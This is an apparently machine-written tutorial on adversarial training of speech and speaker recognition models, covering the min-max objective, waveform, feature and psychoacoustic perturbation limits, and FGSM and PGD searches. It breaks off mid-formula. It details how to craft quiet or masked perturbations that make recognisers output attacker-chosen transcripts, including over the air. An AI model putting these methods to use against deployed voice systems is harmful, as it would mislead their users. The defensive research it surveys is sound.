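# Adversarial training of audio models: the min-max problem, and perturbing both waveforms and acoustic features

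## How speech models take in sound, and what adversarial training does

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, a search procedure slightly alters each example to make the model's answer as wrong as possible, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. Researchers first developed the method for images. Audio researchers use it for speech recognition, which turns speech into text, and speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. These systems convert sound into several numerical forms before producing an answer, and the search can alter any of them.

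### From samples to text

A digital recording of speech is a waveform, a long sequence of numbers that track air pressure, usually 16,000 per second. A single number contains little information about the words. An "ee" differs from an "oo" in how its energy is spread across frequencies over a few hundredths of a second. Many models therefore begin with a fixed calculation, called the front end, that turns the waveform into acoustic features, a compact table of energies by frequency and moment.

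Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has a typical front end and remains in wide use. Cho, Choi and Kim (2026) note in *Stride-k Subsampling* that many language models that accept speech rely on Whisper to process the audio. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the front end's settings in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, and *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) sets out the steps as equations.

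When someone takes one second to say "turn the lights off", the front end first cuts the 16,000 samples into frames of 25 milliseconds (400 samples). A new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames share 60% of their samples. A window function fades each frame out at its edges so that the cut does not add false frequencies. The Fourier transform then rewrites each frame as a sum of pure tones and gives the strength of each. Next, a bank of 80 overlapping triangular filters adds up the energy in 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing, so they are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones. The front end then takes the logarithm of each sum, which compresses the huge range between loud and quiet. The result is a log-mel spectrogram of roughly 100 frames by 80 bands, or about 8,000 numbers. Some systems apply one more transform and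 keep a shorter summary, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

The frames are the neural network's input. Two layers of small sliding filters (convolutions) condense them into one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio. An encoder then adds information from the rest of the recording to each vector. These vectors are learned representations because training shaped the calculation that produces them. A decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the encoder's vectors and the text so far.

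Other models skip the fixed front end. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applies seven blocks of convolutions directly to the samples. Each output vector covers 400 samples, the same 25 milliseconds as a Whisper frame, and one second of audio yields 49 vectors. After further layers, the recogniser assigns probabilities to characters at each step, and a simple rule merges repeated characters into words. The loss function for this scheme is called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The widely used speech networks HuBERT and WavLM have the same convolutional stage.

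RawNet3, a speaker recogniser from *Pushing the limits of raw waveform speaker recognition* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2022), also takes the waveform as input, and it outputs a vector that characterises the voice. Its learned filters are about 15 milliseconds long and advance 3 milliseconds at a time. RawNet3 then takes the logarithm of the filter outputs and normalises them, so its first stage resembles a spectrogram with filters that are adjusted during training. When Jung and colleagues removed the logarithm and normalisation, the error rate rose from 1.05% to 1.23%.

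A model with a fixed front end is still vulnerable to changes to the waveform. The log-mel steps are differentiable, so anyone with the model's weights can calculate how a small change to any of the 16,000 samples would affect the final output.

### Adversarial examples in speech

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the best-known case in speech. They took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, and chose ten false transcripts at random for each. For every pair, they found a quiet addition to the waveform that made Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, output exactly the false transcript. On average the addition peaked 31 decibels below the speech, at about a thirty-fifth of its amplitude, which Carlini and Wagner compare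 to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences and speech as silence. DeepSpeech reads mel-based features, so the attack computed derivatives back through the feature extraction to the waveform samples.

This attack was white-box and targeted. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights, and so can compute its gradients, the derivatives that show how to change the input to get the desired output. A black-box attacker lacks this access and often prepares the attack on a surrogate, a similar model that is open to inspection, hoping that it transfers to the hidden one. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) uses white-box attacks for most of its tests because they don't assume that any part of the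 model stays secret. The strongest attacks reduced a speaker recogniser's accuracy from 94% to 0%.

A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. An untargeted attack on transcription may gain the attacker little, as when it turns "sentence" into "sentense", and for this reason Carlini and Wagner thought such attacks mostly uninteresting. But an untargeted attack that garbles most of a transcript makes the recogniser useless, and much of the later work on defences measures that kind of damage.

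### Measuring the damage and the disturbance

The usual measure of damage to a transcript is the word error rate (WER). Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, give the formula:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number spoken. If "turn the lights off" is transcribed as "turn lights on", one word was deleted and one was substituted, so the WER is 2/4, or 50%. Insertions can raise the WER above 100%. When Cho and colleagues discarded three out of every four vectors entering the encoder of the smallest Whisper model, its WER reached 253.8%.

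WER weights all words equally, so changing "off" to "on", which reverses a command, counts the same as misspelling a name. Formatting also affects the score. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before scoring cut WER by up to half on several datasets, often because of minor differences such as how the reference transcripts space contractions. For Chinese, researchers usually count characters instead of words. For tasks with a single right answer, such as identifying the speaker, they measure accuracy, both without an attack (clean accuracy) and under attack (robust accuracy).

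The size of the disturbance needs its own number, because a loud enough noise defeats any recogniser. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the average power of the speech with that of the perturbation:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{perturbation}}}$$

At an SNR of 0 dB, the speech and the perturbation have equal power. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the perturbation, and at 30 dB, 1,000 times, so a higher SNR means a quieter attack. Carlini and Wagner's −31 dB can't be converted to an SNR just by flipping its sign, because they compared peaks, while SNR is a ratio of average powers.

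### The min-max objective

Ordinary training searches for weights θ, the adjustable numbers inside a network, that make the model's average error small. A loss function L scores the error on one example, and it is low when the model gives high probability to the correct answer y for the input x. With E for the average over the training data, the goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

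Adversarial training places a second optimisation inside the first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\,\Big]$$

In the formula, x is a recording, y is its correct transcript, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker is assumed able to make. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation chooses the weights θ that make this worst loss, averaged over all recordings, as small as possible. The transcript y stays fixed throughout, on the assumption that every perturbation in S leaves the words the same to a human listener.

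Engineers have long trained speech models on noisy copies of recordings, but random noise gives the model an average perturbation, while the formula above uses the worst one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how large this difference is with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each of n inputs can move by at most ε, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every input in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. Random moves mostly cancel, so if the weights are all of equal size, random signs typically shift the total by only about εm√n. For one second of audio, n is 16,000, so the attacker's shift is about 126 times larger for the same ε.

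Real recognisers are not linear, but they show a similar gap. Cho and colleagues added random white noise to 200 clean recordings and ran them through Whisper-small. WER rose from 4.72% to 4.84% at 20 dB, and to 27.73% at 0 dB, where the noise is as powerful as the speech. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the same model with small perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the perturbation to increase the loss. WER rose from 4.75% to 61.06%. The two experiments used different recordings, but that is unlikely to explain a gap that size.

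Training on random noise does little to reduce errors on adversarial examples. A handwritten-digit classifier tested by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

### Where the method came from

Before 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues had trained image models on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, but finding each adversarial example took a lot of computation. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this search with a single step along the sign of the gradient, which was fast enough to repeat throughout training. Mądry and colleagues then put attacks and defences into one formula, drawing on a tradition of worst-case optimisation that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. If the worst-case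 loss on a set of examples is small, no perturbation in S can fool the model on them. This guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside S, and in practice the inner search finds a bad perturbation without proving that it is the worst. Under the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried, their models still classified over 89% of handwritten digits correctly but only 46% of small colour photographs.

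Speech researchers took up the idea in 2018, at first for a different purpose. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, wanted recognisers that cope with street noise and poor microphones, and they did not test against attackers at all. They perturbed acoustic features with Goodfellow's single step. On Aurora-4, a test set of read news sentences with added noise and microphone distortion, their model reached a WER of 8.50%, against 9.48% with random perturbations of the same size and 9.70% with none. (Sun and colleagues themselves reserved the phrase "adversarial training" for another technique, which teaches a network to ignore differences between recording conditions. Older speech papers often use it that way.)

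In 2020, Jati and colleagues used the min-max objective to defend speaker recognition against attacks. They perturbed the waveform at about 30 dB SNR and found PGD-based adversarial training the best of the defences they compared. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) uses PGD with the same 30 dB limit to train large speech networks whose internal representations change less under attack.

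### Which level to perturb

The min-max formula does not specify where to add δ. If a recogniser is split into two stages, with g for the front end or early layers and h for everything after, training can add the perturbation before the first stage, giving h(g(x + δ)), or after it, giving h(g(x) + δ). Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, wrote out both versions for speech and chose the second. They added δ to a learned representation of phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, hoping to keep accuracy on clean speech. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier faced the same choice with images and found the evidence inconsistent. In their own networks, perturbing hidden layers often backfired because the network could make its internal values so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

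Liao and colleagues' results are the main reason to think that adversarial training at one level is not enough. Training on perturbed waveforms worked well against a similar attack, cutting Whisper-small's WER under PGD from 61.06% to 8.69%. They then perturbed a learned representation of the speech instead, and used a vocoder, a network that turns representations back into sound, to produce new audio. The defended model's WER on that audio was 71.26%.

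Training may not need to include perturbed features, because the vocoder's output is itself a waveform, and subtracting the original recording from it leaves a waveform perturbation. Either that perturbation lies outside the set S used in training, which a wider set might fix, or it lies inside S and the training search missed it, which a stronger search might fix. Neither fix would change the features. The result also has no direct bearing on training with perturbed spectrograms, because Liao and colleagues perturbed learned representations. The question to test is whether a robust audio model needs training on both perturbed waveforms and perturbed features, or whether training on one, with suitable limits and a strong enough search, also protects against attacks made through the other.

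## Setting the limits: what the perturbation may change

The min-max objective minimizes the model's loss under the worst perturbation in a set S, so researchers have to define S before training. If S is too small, an attacker can use a change that training never covered. If S is too large, it includes changes that turn one word into another, and the model learns to give answers that are no longer correct. Researchers usually limit the change to each sample of the waveform, the total energy of the perturbation, or the change to each entry of a spectrogram.

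### Limits on the waveform

The simplest rule is that no sample may move by more than ε:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{sample}} = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every sample } i\}$$

Papers call this set an L∞ ball and write the condition as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), which presents a detector for adversarial audio, measures distortion this way. The rule is easy to enforce. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacks models that take audio alongside two other kinds of input. Its perturbation lasts 10 seconds and has 160,000 samples, and after each update the attack clips any value beyond ±ε back to ±ε.

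A fixed ε is the same for loud and quiet recordings. Software usually stores samples as numbers between −1 and 1, and a speech recording might have a root-mean-square (RMS) value, a kind of average size, of 0.05. An ε of 0.0016 is about 3% of that value. In a quieter recording with an RMS of 0.01, the same ε is 16% of the RMS, and the SNR can fall to 16 dB.

An energy limit scales with the recording:

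$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{energy}} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_2 \le \|x\|_2 \cdot 10^{-s/20}\}$$

Here ‖x‖₂ is the norm of the recording, the square root of the sum of its squared samples, and s is the lowest SNR allowed, in decibels. The formula divides by 20, where the definition of SNR multiplies by 10, because power is proportional to the square of the norm. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) enforces the limit by multiplying any perturbation that is too large by a single factor that reduces its norm to the budget. It then clips the perturbed recording to the range from −1 to 1 to keep the audio valid.

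At 30 dB, the perturbation's norm is 3.2% of the recording's. The two have the same number of samples, so their RMS values have the same ratio. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, the perturbation can have an RMS of up to 0.0016. Each additional 6 dB roughly halves this limit.

| Lowest SNR allowed | Perturbation norm, as a share of the recording's | Perturbation RMS for speech of RMS 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
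| 20 dB | 10% | 0.0050 |
| 24 dB | 6.3% | 0.0032 |
| 27 dB | 4.5% | 0.0022 |
| 30 dB | 3.2% | 0.0016 |
| 36 dB | 1.6% | 0.0008 |
| 40 dB | 1.0% | 0.0005 |

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* trains at an SNR of 30 dB and tests at SNRs from 24 to 36 dB. The perturbation at 24 dB has four times the amplitude of the one at 36 dB, so a robustness figure means little without the SNR used in the test.

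An energy limit also doesn't restrict where the energy goes. For one second of speech with an RMS of 0.05, the 30 dB limit allows a perturbation with a norm of 0.2. Spread evenly, that perturbation changes each of the 16,000 samples by 0.0016. But an attacker could also put all the energy into one sample, changing it by 0.2, four times the RMS of the speech. A listener would hear a click. A per-sample limit of 0.0016 rules out the click, and every perturbation it allows also meets the 30 dB energy limit.

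Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, use this relationship to get a per-sample limit that adapts to loudness. They defend speech recognisers that organisations have adapted from public models, and they compute ε separately for each recording from its average power P(x):

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{P(x)}{10^{27/10}}}$$

No perturbation within this ε can have more than about 1/500 of the speech's power, so the SNR is always at least 27 dB.

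The type of limit can affect which defence looks best. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 transformations meant to remove perturbations from a speaker recogniser's input. Two transformations of the waveform worked best against attacks that limited the change to each waveform sample. Transformations of the acoustic features often did better against white-box attacks that measured the perturbation by its overall norm. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence.

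### Limits on acoustic features

At the feature level, the front end has already turned the recording into a table g(x), and δ is a table of the same shape. For a log-mel spectrogram with frames t and bands b, the counterpart of the per-sample limit is

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{feature}} = \{\delta : |\delta_{t,b}| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every frame } t \text{ and band } b\}$$

In a log spectrogram that uses natural logarithms, adding ε to an entry multiplies the energy in that band by e^ε. An ε of 0.1 therefore lets the energy in any band rise by up to 10.5% or fall by up to 9.5%, whether the band holds a loud vowel or near-silence. Applied before the logarithm, the same limit allows the same absolute change in every band, which is trivial in a loud band and enormous in a quiet one. Many front ends also normalise the spectrogram before it reaches the model, so papers that report "a perturbation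 of 0.1 on the spectrogram" are comparable only if they use the same scaling and normalisation.

### Why waveform and feature limits do not match

The logarithm makes quiet parts of a spectrogram very sensitive to small amounts of added sound. Suppose a perturbation adds energy of 10⁻⁵ to a mel band. If the band's energy was 10⁻⁶, it is now 11 times larger and its natural logarithm rises by 2.4. If the band's energy was 1, the logarithm rises by only 0.00001. (This assumes that the energies simply add, as they do on average for unrelated sounds. An attacker who lines up the perturbation's waves with those of the speech can get changes of about 2.9 and 0.006.)

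A perturbation well within a 30 dB waveform limit can therefore far exceed a log-mel limit of 0.1. Allowing it would require a log-mel limit of at least 2.4, which would also let every loud band change by a factor of up to eleven. Changes that large could easily turn one vowel into another.

A change can also be small in the log-mel features but large in the waveform. Raising every log-energy by 0.1 stays within the log-mel limit and increases the clip's amplitude by 5.1%, which is less than half a decibel, so nobody would mishear a word. But the added 5.1% is a waveform perturbation with an SNR of 25.8 dB, which breaks a 30 dB limit. Flipping the sign of every sample is a more extreme case. It leaves the log-mel table unchanged and sounds the same, but the perturbation is −2x, which has twice the amplitude of the speech and an SNR of −6 dB. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) point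 out in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* that shifting audio by a few milliseconds also produces a very large sample-by-sample error with almost no loss of intelligibility.

Real attacks appear to exploit the quiet regions of a recording. Speech has much less energy at high frequencies than at low ones. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) compares the mel spectrograms of a recording and its adversarial version, and finds the clearest increase in energy at high frequencies and in the background. The comparison covers only one pair of recordings, but it is consistent with the fact that a small amount of added energy changes the model's input most where the speech is weakest.

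No fixed rule therefore converts a waveform budget into a feature budget. Liao and colleagues compared waveform attacks with their own attack on learned representations, whose budget was 10% of the representation's norm. They called exact matching of norms across the two "not meaningful" and matched the attacks on sound quality instead. They tried each attack at a range of strengths, rated the results with three automatic scores of speech quality, and discarded any setting that scored below 2.5 on any of them. From the remaining settings for each attack, they kept the one that caused the most errors on the surrogate model. This is fairer than comparing two unrelated values of ε, but a threshold of 2.5 could still allow audible damage, since clean recordings scored between 3.07 and 3.76.

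### Spectrograms that no recording could produce

Training can add any δ to a spectrogram, but the result may not be the spectrogram of any sound, because frames overlap. A 400-sample frame begins every 160 samples, so the frames immediately before and after a given frame together cover all of its samples. If both of those frames are silent, the one between them must be silent too, so no sound has a spectrogram with one loud frame between two silent ones.

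Most tables of spectrogram values correspond to no waveform, because a table holds more numbers than the waveform has samples. The Fourier transform turns the 400 samples of a frame into 201 frequencies, each with a strength (magnitude) and a phase, which records where in its cycle the wave begins. Two of the phases carry almost no information, so a frame still amounts to 400 numbers. One second of audio has about 100 frames, or 40,000 numbers, all computed from 16,000 samples. *Consistent ICA* (2020), a paper on separating mixed sounds, describes the spectrograms of real signals as a subspace with only as many dimensions as there are samples. Researchers call a spectrogram in this subspace consistent, and *DiffPhase* (2022) notes that only consistent spectrograms correspond to a waveform. *A Flexible Online Framework for Projection-Based STFT Phase Retrieval* (2023) gives a practical test,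 which is to convert the spectrogram to a waveform, compute the spectrogram of that waveform, and check whether it equals the original.

Speech models usually drop the phase, which leaves about 20,100 magnitudes per second. This is still more than the waveform's 16,000 samples per second, so almost any arbitrary change to the magnitudes gives a table that no waveform matches exactly. A log-mel table has only about 8,000 entries per second, so many waveforms share the same table, and the number of entries alone doesn't rule out a matching waveform after a small change. The overlap between frames still rules one out for some changes, as the silent-frame example shows. Where a matching waveform exists, it may be much further from the original recording than the size of the feature change suggests.

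An attacker who has designed a spectrogram and needs a sound file has to fill in the missing phase. The standard method is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which *GLA-Grad++* (2025) describes as alternating between two steps. The algorithm first combines the desired magnitudes with random phases. The first step converts the result into a waveform and computes that waveform's spectrogram, which is consistent but has somewhat different magnitudes. The second keeps the new phases and restores the desired magnitudes. *From Spikes to Speech* (2025) explains that this works because overlapping frames share samples and each tone's energy leaks into neighbouring frequencies, so the magnitudes contain information about the phase.

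The algorithm settles on a local minimum, a waveform whose magnitudes are close to the target and can't be improved by further small steps. If the target is inconsistent, some mismatch always remains. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) states that for an artificially created spectrogram, the algorithm may not produce good audio however long it runs. Estimated phases also tend to add audible noise, according to *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems* (2021). An attacker who starts from a real recording can largely avoid this by reusing its phases.

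Papers disagree about how hard it is to turn an adversarial spectrogram back into audio. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) reports no technical difficulty, while *Beyond $L_p$ clipping* (2021) stresses that changed magnitudes prevent a perfect inversion. Both claims hold, because it is easy to get some audio out of the spectrogram, but that audio loses the inconsistent part of the perturbation. The features the model computes from it therefore differ from the ones the attacker designed.

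A perturbation made to a spectrogram can still fool a network after the audio is rebuilt. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) attacks networks that read spectrograms, rebuilds the audio, and uses it to fool networks that read waveforms. It also raises the question of whether a change too faint to see in a picture of the spectrogram is too faint to hear. Rebuilding loses some of the signal, and Hussain and colleagues used this loss as a defence. They convert incoming audio to a mel spectrogram and back, and flag it as adversarial if the transcript changes a lot. This was harder to evade than simple filtering or compression, even for attackers who knew the method. An attacker can reduce the loss by including the rebuilding step in the search, as Liao and colleagues did with their vocoder, so that the search favours perturbations that survive rebuilding.

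Impossible spectrograms matter for training because the inner maximisation searches S for the single worst table. If no sound can produce that table, the model trains against an attack that nobody could carry out through a microphone or a sound file. The model improves mainly on the perturbations it is trained on, and it may lose clean accuracy by learning to resist inputs that can't occur. Security would not suffer if the model learned to withstand everything in S, since that includes the realistic perturbations, but in practice training never gets that far.

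Computer security researchers have met the same problem with malware detectors, which read a list of features extracted from a program. A changed feature list may correspond to no working program, which *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls the inverse feature-mapping problem. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that training a malware detector on perturbed features gave no noticeable protection against an attack that modified real programs, even with a budget four times larger. The feature attacks changed either a few features or nearly all of them, while the real attack moved the features in other directions.

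Audio is a more favourable case. A malware detector's feature extraction often has no usable gradient, while the log-mel calculation is smooth, so small changes to the sound cause small, predictable changes to most features. The gains that Sun and colleagues got on noisy speech also suggest that perturbed features at least partly resemble the changes that real sound causes. The malware result is a reason to test feature-trained speech models with actual audio, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

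### What a listener can hear

Many papers, including *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025), use SNR to measure how imperceptible an attack is. Because SNR is averaged over the whole recording, an attack can meet an SNR limit and still add noise that people would hear in quiet moments. A steady hiss with an RMS of 0.0016 meets a 30 dB limit for speech of RMS 0.05, and loud vowels largely cover it. In a pause, the hiss is easier to hear because it is about three times as strong as a background with an RMS of 0.0005.

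Hearing also depends on pitch and timing. A sound can mask (hide) a quieter one close to it in frequency, as when a 1,000 Hz tone hides a fainter one at 990 Hz. It can also mask sounds that come shortly before or after it. *HarmonicAttack* (2025), which removes hidden watermarks from audio, says that SNR leaves out factors such as masking and the ear's uneven sensitivity to different frequencies. It cites ITU-R BS.1387, an international standard for measuring audio quality, which describes conventional measures such as SNR as no longer adequate.

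*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) compared SNR with the judgments of 200 volunteers, who rated how similar 18,000 altered music clips sounded to the originals. The rank correlation between SNR and the ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean both ranked the clips in the same order. When listeners instead chose which of two altered clips was closer to the original, the correlation was 0.26. The alterations included changes of pitch and speed as well as added noise, and SNR compares clips sample by sample, which makes no sense when one plays 10% faster. SNR would probably have done better on additive noise alone, which is what most waveform attacks produce.

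A psychoacoustic limit uses masking directly. Schwarzer and colleagues used one to attack denoisers, networks that remove background noise from speech. For each frame t and frequency f, they calculate from the recording a threshold θ, the level below which an added sound should be inaudible. The perturbation's power in decibels, written PSD, must stay under it:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{masking}} = \{\delta : \mathrm{PSD}(\delta)_{t,f} \le \theta_{t,f} \ \text{for every } t \text{ and } f\}$$

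The attack enforces the limit after every update. It computes the perturbation's spectrogram, reduces each entry that exceeds its threshold, and leaves the phases unchanged. The thresholds come from the model of hearing used in MP3 compression, extended to include masking over time. A loud sound raises the thresholds for up to 100 milliseconds after it and up to 20 milliseconds before it. Listeners in earlier studies had detected perturbations that met the standard thresholds, so Schwarzer and colleagues lowered them all by 12 dB, to about a sixteenth of the power.

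They then compared this limit with simpler ones on one speech sample and one denoiser, adjusting the simpler limits until the attacks did about the same damage. Perturbations under plain norm limits put energy at frequencies and moments where people notice it. When the limit left out masking over time, the attack needed thresholds 3.6 dB higher to do about the same damage. In a listening test with thresholds lowered by 16 dB, 15 audio researchers correctly told attacked clips from unattacked ones 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Accuracy varied widely between listeners and between clips. With only 12 pairs of clips, the test shows that the attack is hard to hear but can't show that it is inaudible.

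Masking can also serve as a penalty rather than a strict limit. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) attacks tokenizers, which turn speech into discrete units for language models. Its attack keeps every sample within ±ε and penalizes any energy above the masking threshold. The perturbation can still exceed the threshold if the added damage to the model outweighs the penalty, so the threshold no longer guarantees that the perturbation is inaudible.

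A perturbation can meet a psychoacoustic limit without meeting an SNR limit, and vice versa. Masking allows strong perturbations under loud speech but almost none in silence. An attack that must satisfy both limits has fewer options, so it should do less damage. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness*, the defended wav2vec 2.0 model had a keyword-spotting accuracy of 79.5% under an attack constrained by both masking and a 30 dB SNR limit, compared with 69.5% under a standard PGD-type attack with only the SNR limit.

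A third option is to learn a measure of similarity from people's judgements and use that as the limit. Liu and colleagues trained a network whose distances between clips correlated with listeners' choices (0.65), and defined S as all audio within a fixed distance of the original. Training a music-genre classifier this way gave 46.5% accuracy under the worst of several perceptual attacks, compared with 33.0% for training with an ordinary norm limit. Some of that gain may have come from the similarity network, because the classifier used that network's output as input.

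Training doesn't require the perturbation to be inaudible, though. The min-max objective assumes only that the words stay the same, and people can understand speech through an audible hiss. Inaudibility matters when the concern is an attack that nobody notices. If a company transcribes calls that no person ever hears, attackers have no reason to be quiet, and a limit of 20 dB may be more realistic than 30 dB.

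### Matching the limits to the attacker

What an attacker knows and what an attacker can change are separate questions. Chen and colleagues classify attackers by whether they know the model and whether they know the defence. *From Environmental Sound Representation* makes access depend on knowledge, so an attacker with full knowledge feeds altered spectrograms straight into the model, while one without it can submit only audio. But knowing a model's weights does not let an attacker change its intermediate values. Carlini and Wagner, for example, knew everything about DeepSpeech and still had to put their changes into the waveform.

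Someone who uploads a sound file controls every sample, so a waveform limit is the natural starting point. The perturbed samples must stay between −1 and 1. Saving the file in the common 16-bit format rounds them to steps of about 0.00003, which is too fine to remove a perturbation with an RMS of 0.0016. If a person may listen to the file, a masking limit describes the threat better than an SNR limit does. An uploader can also submit audio that a vocoder has rebuilt from altered representations. Like a recording with its signs flipped, this audio may sound almost identical to the original but differ greatly from it sample by sample, so a small ball around the original waveform will not cover it. Covering it requires a limit based on features or on how the audio sounds.

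An attacker with a loudspeaker has less control, because the room adds echoes before the sound reaches the microphone. These echoes are modeled with a room impulse response r, a filter that blurs the sound over time. Schwarzer and colleagues applied their limit to the perturbation after this filter, as it arrives at the microphone. Simple clipping no longer works there, because changing one moment of the played sound affects many later moments of the recording. They instead used gradient descent to find a perturbation that met the limit, and had to relax the thresholds by 6 dB, which caused slight crackling. The simulated attack still disabled three of their four denoisers. Real equipment adds distortions that the filter leaves out, such as automatic volume control and the compression used in calls. Hussain and colleagues note that earlier physical attacks could fail when the volume, distance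 or brand of loudspeaker changed.

Playing an attack through the air doesn't reliably stop it from working. Liao and colleagues played 100 altered recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23% for these recordings, against 7.45% for clean recordings played the same way. They tested only one indoor setting, with a fixed volume and the phone facing the loudspeaker, which are easy conditions for an attacker. To prepare a model for this threat, developers should pass the training perturbation through a range of room filters before it reaches the model, and set the limit on what the microphone receives.

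A limit on feature perturbations describes a real attacker only if outsiders can supply features directly, as they could if a phone computed the spectrogram and sent it to a server instead of the audio. The server could then receive any table of numbers, including spectrograms that no sound could produce, so training should include those too. If a system accepts only audio, perturbing features can still be used for training, but the limit doesn't describe what an attacker can do. How useful this training is depends on whether the model also resists the feature changes that real audio can cause, which has to be tested by attacking the model with audio.

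## Finding the worst perturbation: the inner maximisation

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation in S that raises the model's loss most. Trying every perturbation is impossible, because even if each of the 16,000 samples in one second of audio could only move up or down by ε, there would be 2^16,000 combinations. The search instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the effect on the loss of raising each sample slightly.

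### A single step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single step that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient once and moves every sample by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

If the loss were linear, no perturbation within the per-sample limit ε would raise it more than the one FGSM chooses. For a recording with three samples, a gradient of (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) and ε = 0.01, FGSM chooses δ = (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), which raises the loss by 0.008 + 0.003 + 0.005 = 0.016.

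If the limit is instead on energy, so that the norm of δ may be at most 0.01, the best δ points along the gradient, and the most influential sample moves furthest. The gradient's norm is √(0.64 + 0.09 + 0.25) ≈ 0.99. Dividing the gradient by 0.99 and multiplying by 0.01 gives δ = (0.0081, −0.0030, 0.0051), which raises the loss by 0.0099. This rise is smaller than FGSM's only because limiting the norm to 0.01 is stricter than limiting each sample's change to 0.01. The FGSM perturbation has a norm of 0.0173, and an attacker free to choose any perturbation with that norm could raise the loss by 0.0171.

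A real network's loss is curved, so the gradient at the original recording may poorly predict the loss a full ε away. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that identify 40 speakers. One network kept 89.2% accuracy against a single step of 0.01. Repeated small steps cut its accuracy to 2.2%, even though they changed each sample by at most 0.001 in total.

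### Repeated steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The name comes from minimisation. Here the steps go uphill.) For one recording, the procedure is:

1. Choose a starting δ at random inside S.
2. Run x + δ through the model, compute the loss, and backpropagate to get the gradient g with respect to δ. The model's weights stay fixed.
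3. Take a step of size α. Under a per-sample limit, add α·sign(g) to δ. Under an energy limit, add α·g/‖g‖₂.
4. If δ is now outside S, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest point in S.
5. Clip x + δ to the legal range for audio samples, from −1 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been K steps, then give x + δ to the model as a training example.

The projection depends on the limit. For a per-sample limit, it cuts each sample of δ back to ±ε separately. For an SNR limit of s decibels, it shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor:

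$$\Pi_{\text{sample}}(\delta)_i = \min\big(\varepsilon, \max(-\varepsilon, \delta_i)\big)$$

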